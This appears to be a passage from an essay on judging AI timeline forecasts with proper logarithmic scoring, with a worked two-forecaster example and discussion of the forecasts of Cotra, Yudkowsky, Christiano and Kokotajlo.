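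Another commenter argued that people can be wrong in both directions. Anthropic had publicly expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" by early 2027, and other prominent writers had pointed to that year. If such timelines prove much too short, the commenter said, Cotra will deserve credit for pushing against them. This is fairer than declaring a winner now, but it still relies on the outcome, since AGI arriving late would make her date look better without making her research on algorithms any more thorough.

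### Scoring forecasts on events that have happened

A better approach is to score the probabilities people gave to many smaller events that have since been decided. The score should be "proper", which means that forecasters expect to do best by giving their real probabilities. The logarithmic score is proper:

score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects an average score of −0.33 if she says 10%, −0.47 if she says 1%, and −0.55 if she says 40%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction.

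Suppose that in 2021 Anna expected slow progress and Ben expected fast progress. They gave these events the following chances:

| Event | Happened? | Anna's chance | Ben's chance | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | Yes | 10% | 40% | −2.30 | −0.92 |
| Three AI developers together earn over $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Yes | 20% | 50% | −1.61 | −0.69 |
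| AI folds laundry as well as the best humans by the end of 2022 | No | 20% | 60% | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| AGI by the end of 2025 | No | 2% | 30% | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Total | | | | −4.16 | −2.88 |

Ben wins by 1.27, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 in his favour. A critic who looked only at the first two rows would put the ratio at 10. If Ben had given AGI a 90% chance instead of 30%, his total would have fallen to −4.83 and Anna would have won, despite his better forecasts on the olympiad and revenue. Four questions are far too few to rank two people. A real comparison should cover many different subjects, so that one correct guess about language models doesn't count several times.

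Part of Bio Anchors can be scored this way. Cotra's spending forecasts would score well, especially compared with the superforecasters', but her forecast of algorithmic progress would score badly.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on at least one forecast. Both thought AI was unlikely to reach the olympiad gold standard by 2025, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI's success favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence.

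The same score shows why nobody can settle the argument about Cotra's AGI date yet. Take again her 15% chance by 2036 and a rival's 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the rival will score 0.98 more than she does, and if it doesn't, she will score 0.35 more. Someone who now gives AGI by 2036 a probability of p should expect:

rival's advantage = 0.98 × p − 0.35 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 26%. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something close to AGI before 2028 at 35% or more, so anyone who agrees should expect the rival to win. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, which should lead people who trust the panel to expect Cotra to win. The project and the panel use different definitions from Cotra's, so the comparison is rough. Both groups of readers would be judging her 2020 forecast by their 2026 beliefs.

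### When early forecasters were wrong

People who gave early dates should also be judged by their reasoning. If thirty people each pick a different year from 2021 to 2050 and AGI arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right whatever their reasons, and will probably become famous while the others are forgotten.

A forecaster's missed dates count as well as their successes. Some people now credit Moravec with having understood AI better than most of his contemporaries, but his first date for AGI was 2010. Suppose one of the researchers who argued for five-year timelines in 2017 gave AGI by 2022 a 50% chance and scaling an 80% chance of continuing to work, while a sceptical colleague gave 5% and 20%. The success of scaling favours the researcher by 4 to 1, but the missed date favours the colleague by 1.9 to 1, which leaves the researcher ahead by about 2 to 1. Someone who remembered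 only the success would put the researcher's advantage at 4 to 1, about twice what it should be.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career, without obviously learning from those that failed. Its author later said that a second version would either drop or better defend its overall claim about how far people should defer to him. Yudkowsky's past mistakes are evidence about his judgement, but they don't refute his arguments against Bio Anchors.

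Eliezer Yudkowsky's more recent statements are hard to score. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, although Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says he did not mean the odds entirely seriously. In December 2022 he guessed that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A commenter took this to imply a median of late 2028 and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for AI able to kill everyone would have been about 2056. If such AI arrived around 2042, the two dates would be equally far off.

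Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things. Another participant recalled refusing to forecast the market for a car material because reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. Avoiding wrong answers can be a good reason not to publish a date, but someone who declines to give probabilities can't later claim the same score as someone who gave good ones.

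In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, in 2027, compared with 13 years for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. If 2027 passes without such AI, that result alone will favour Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's by at most two to one, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome about a 50% chance.
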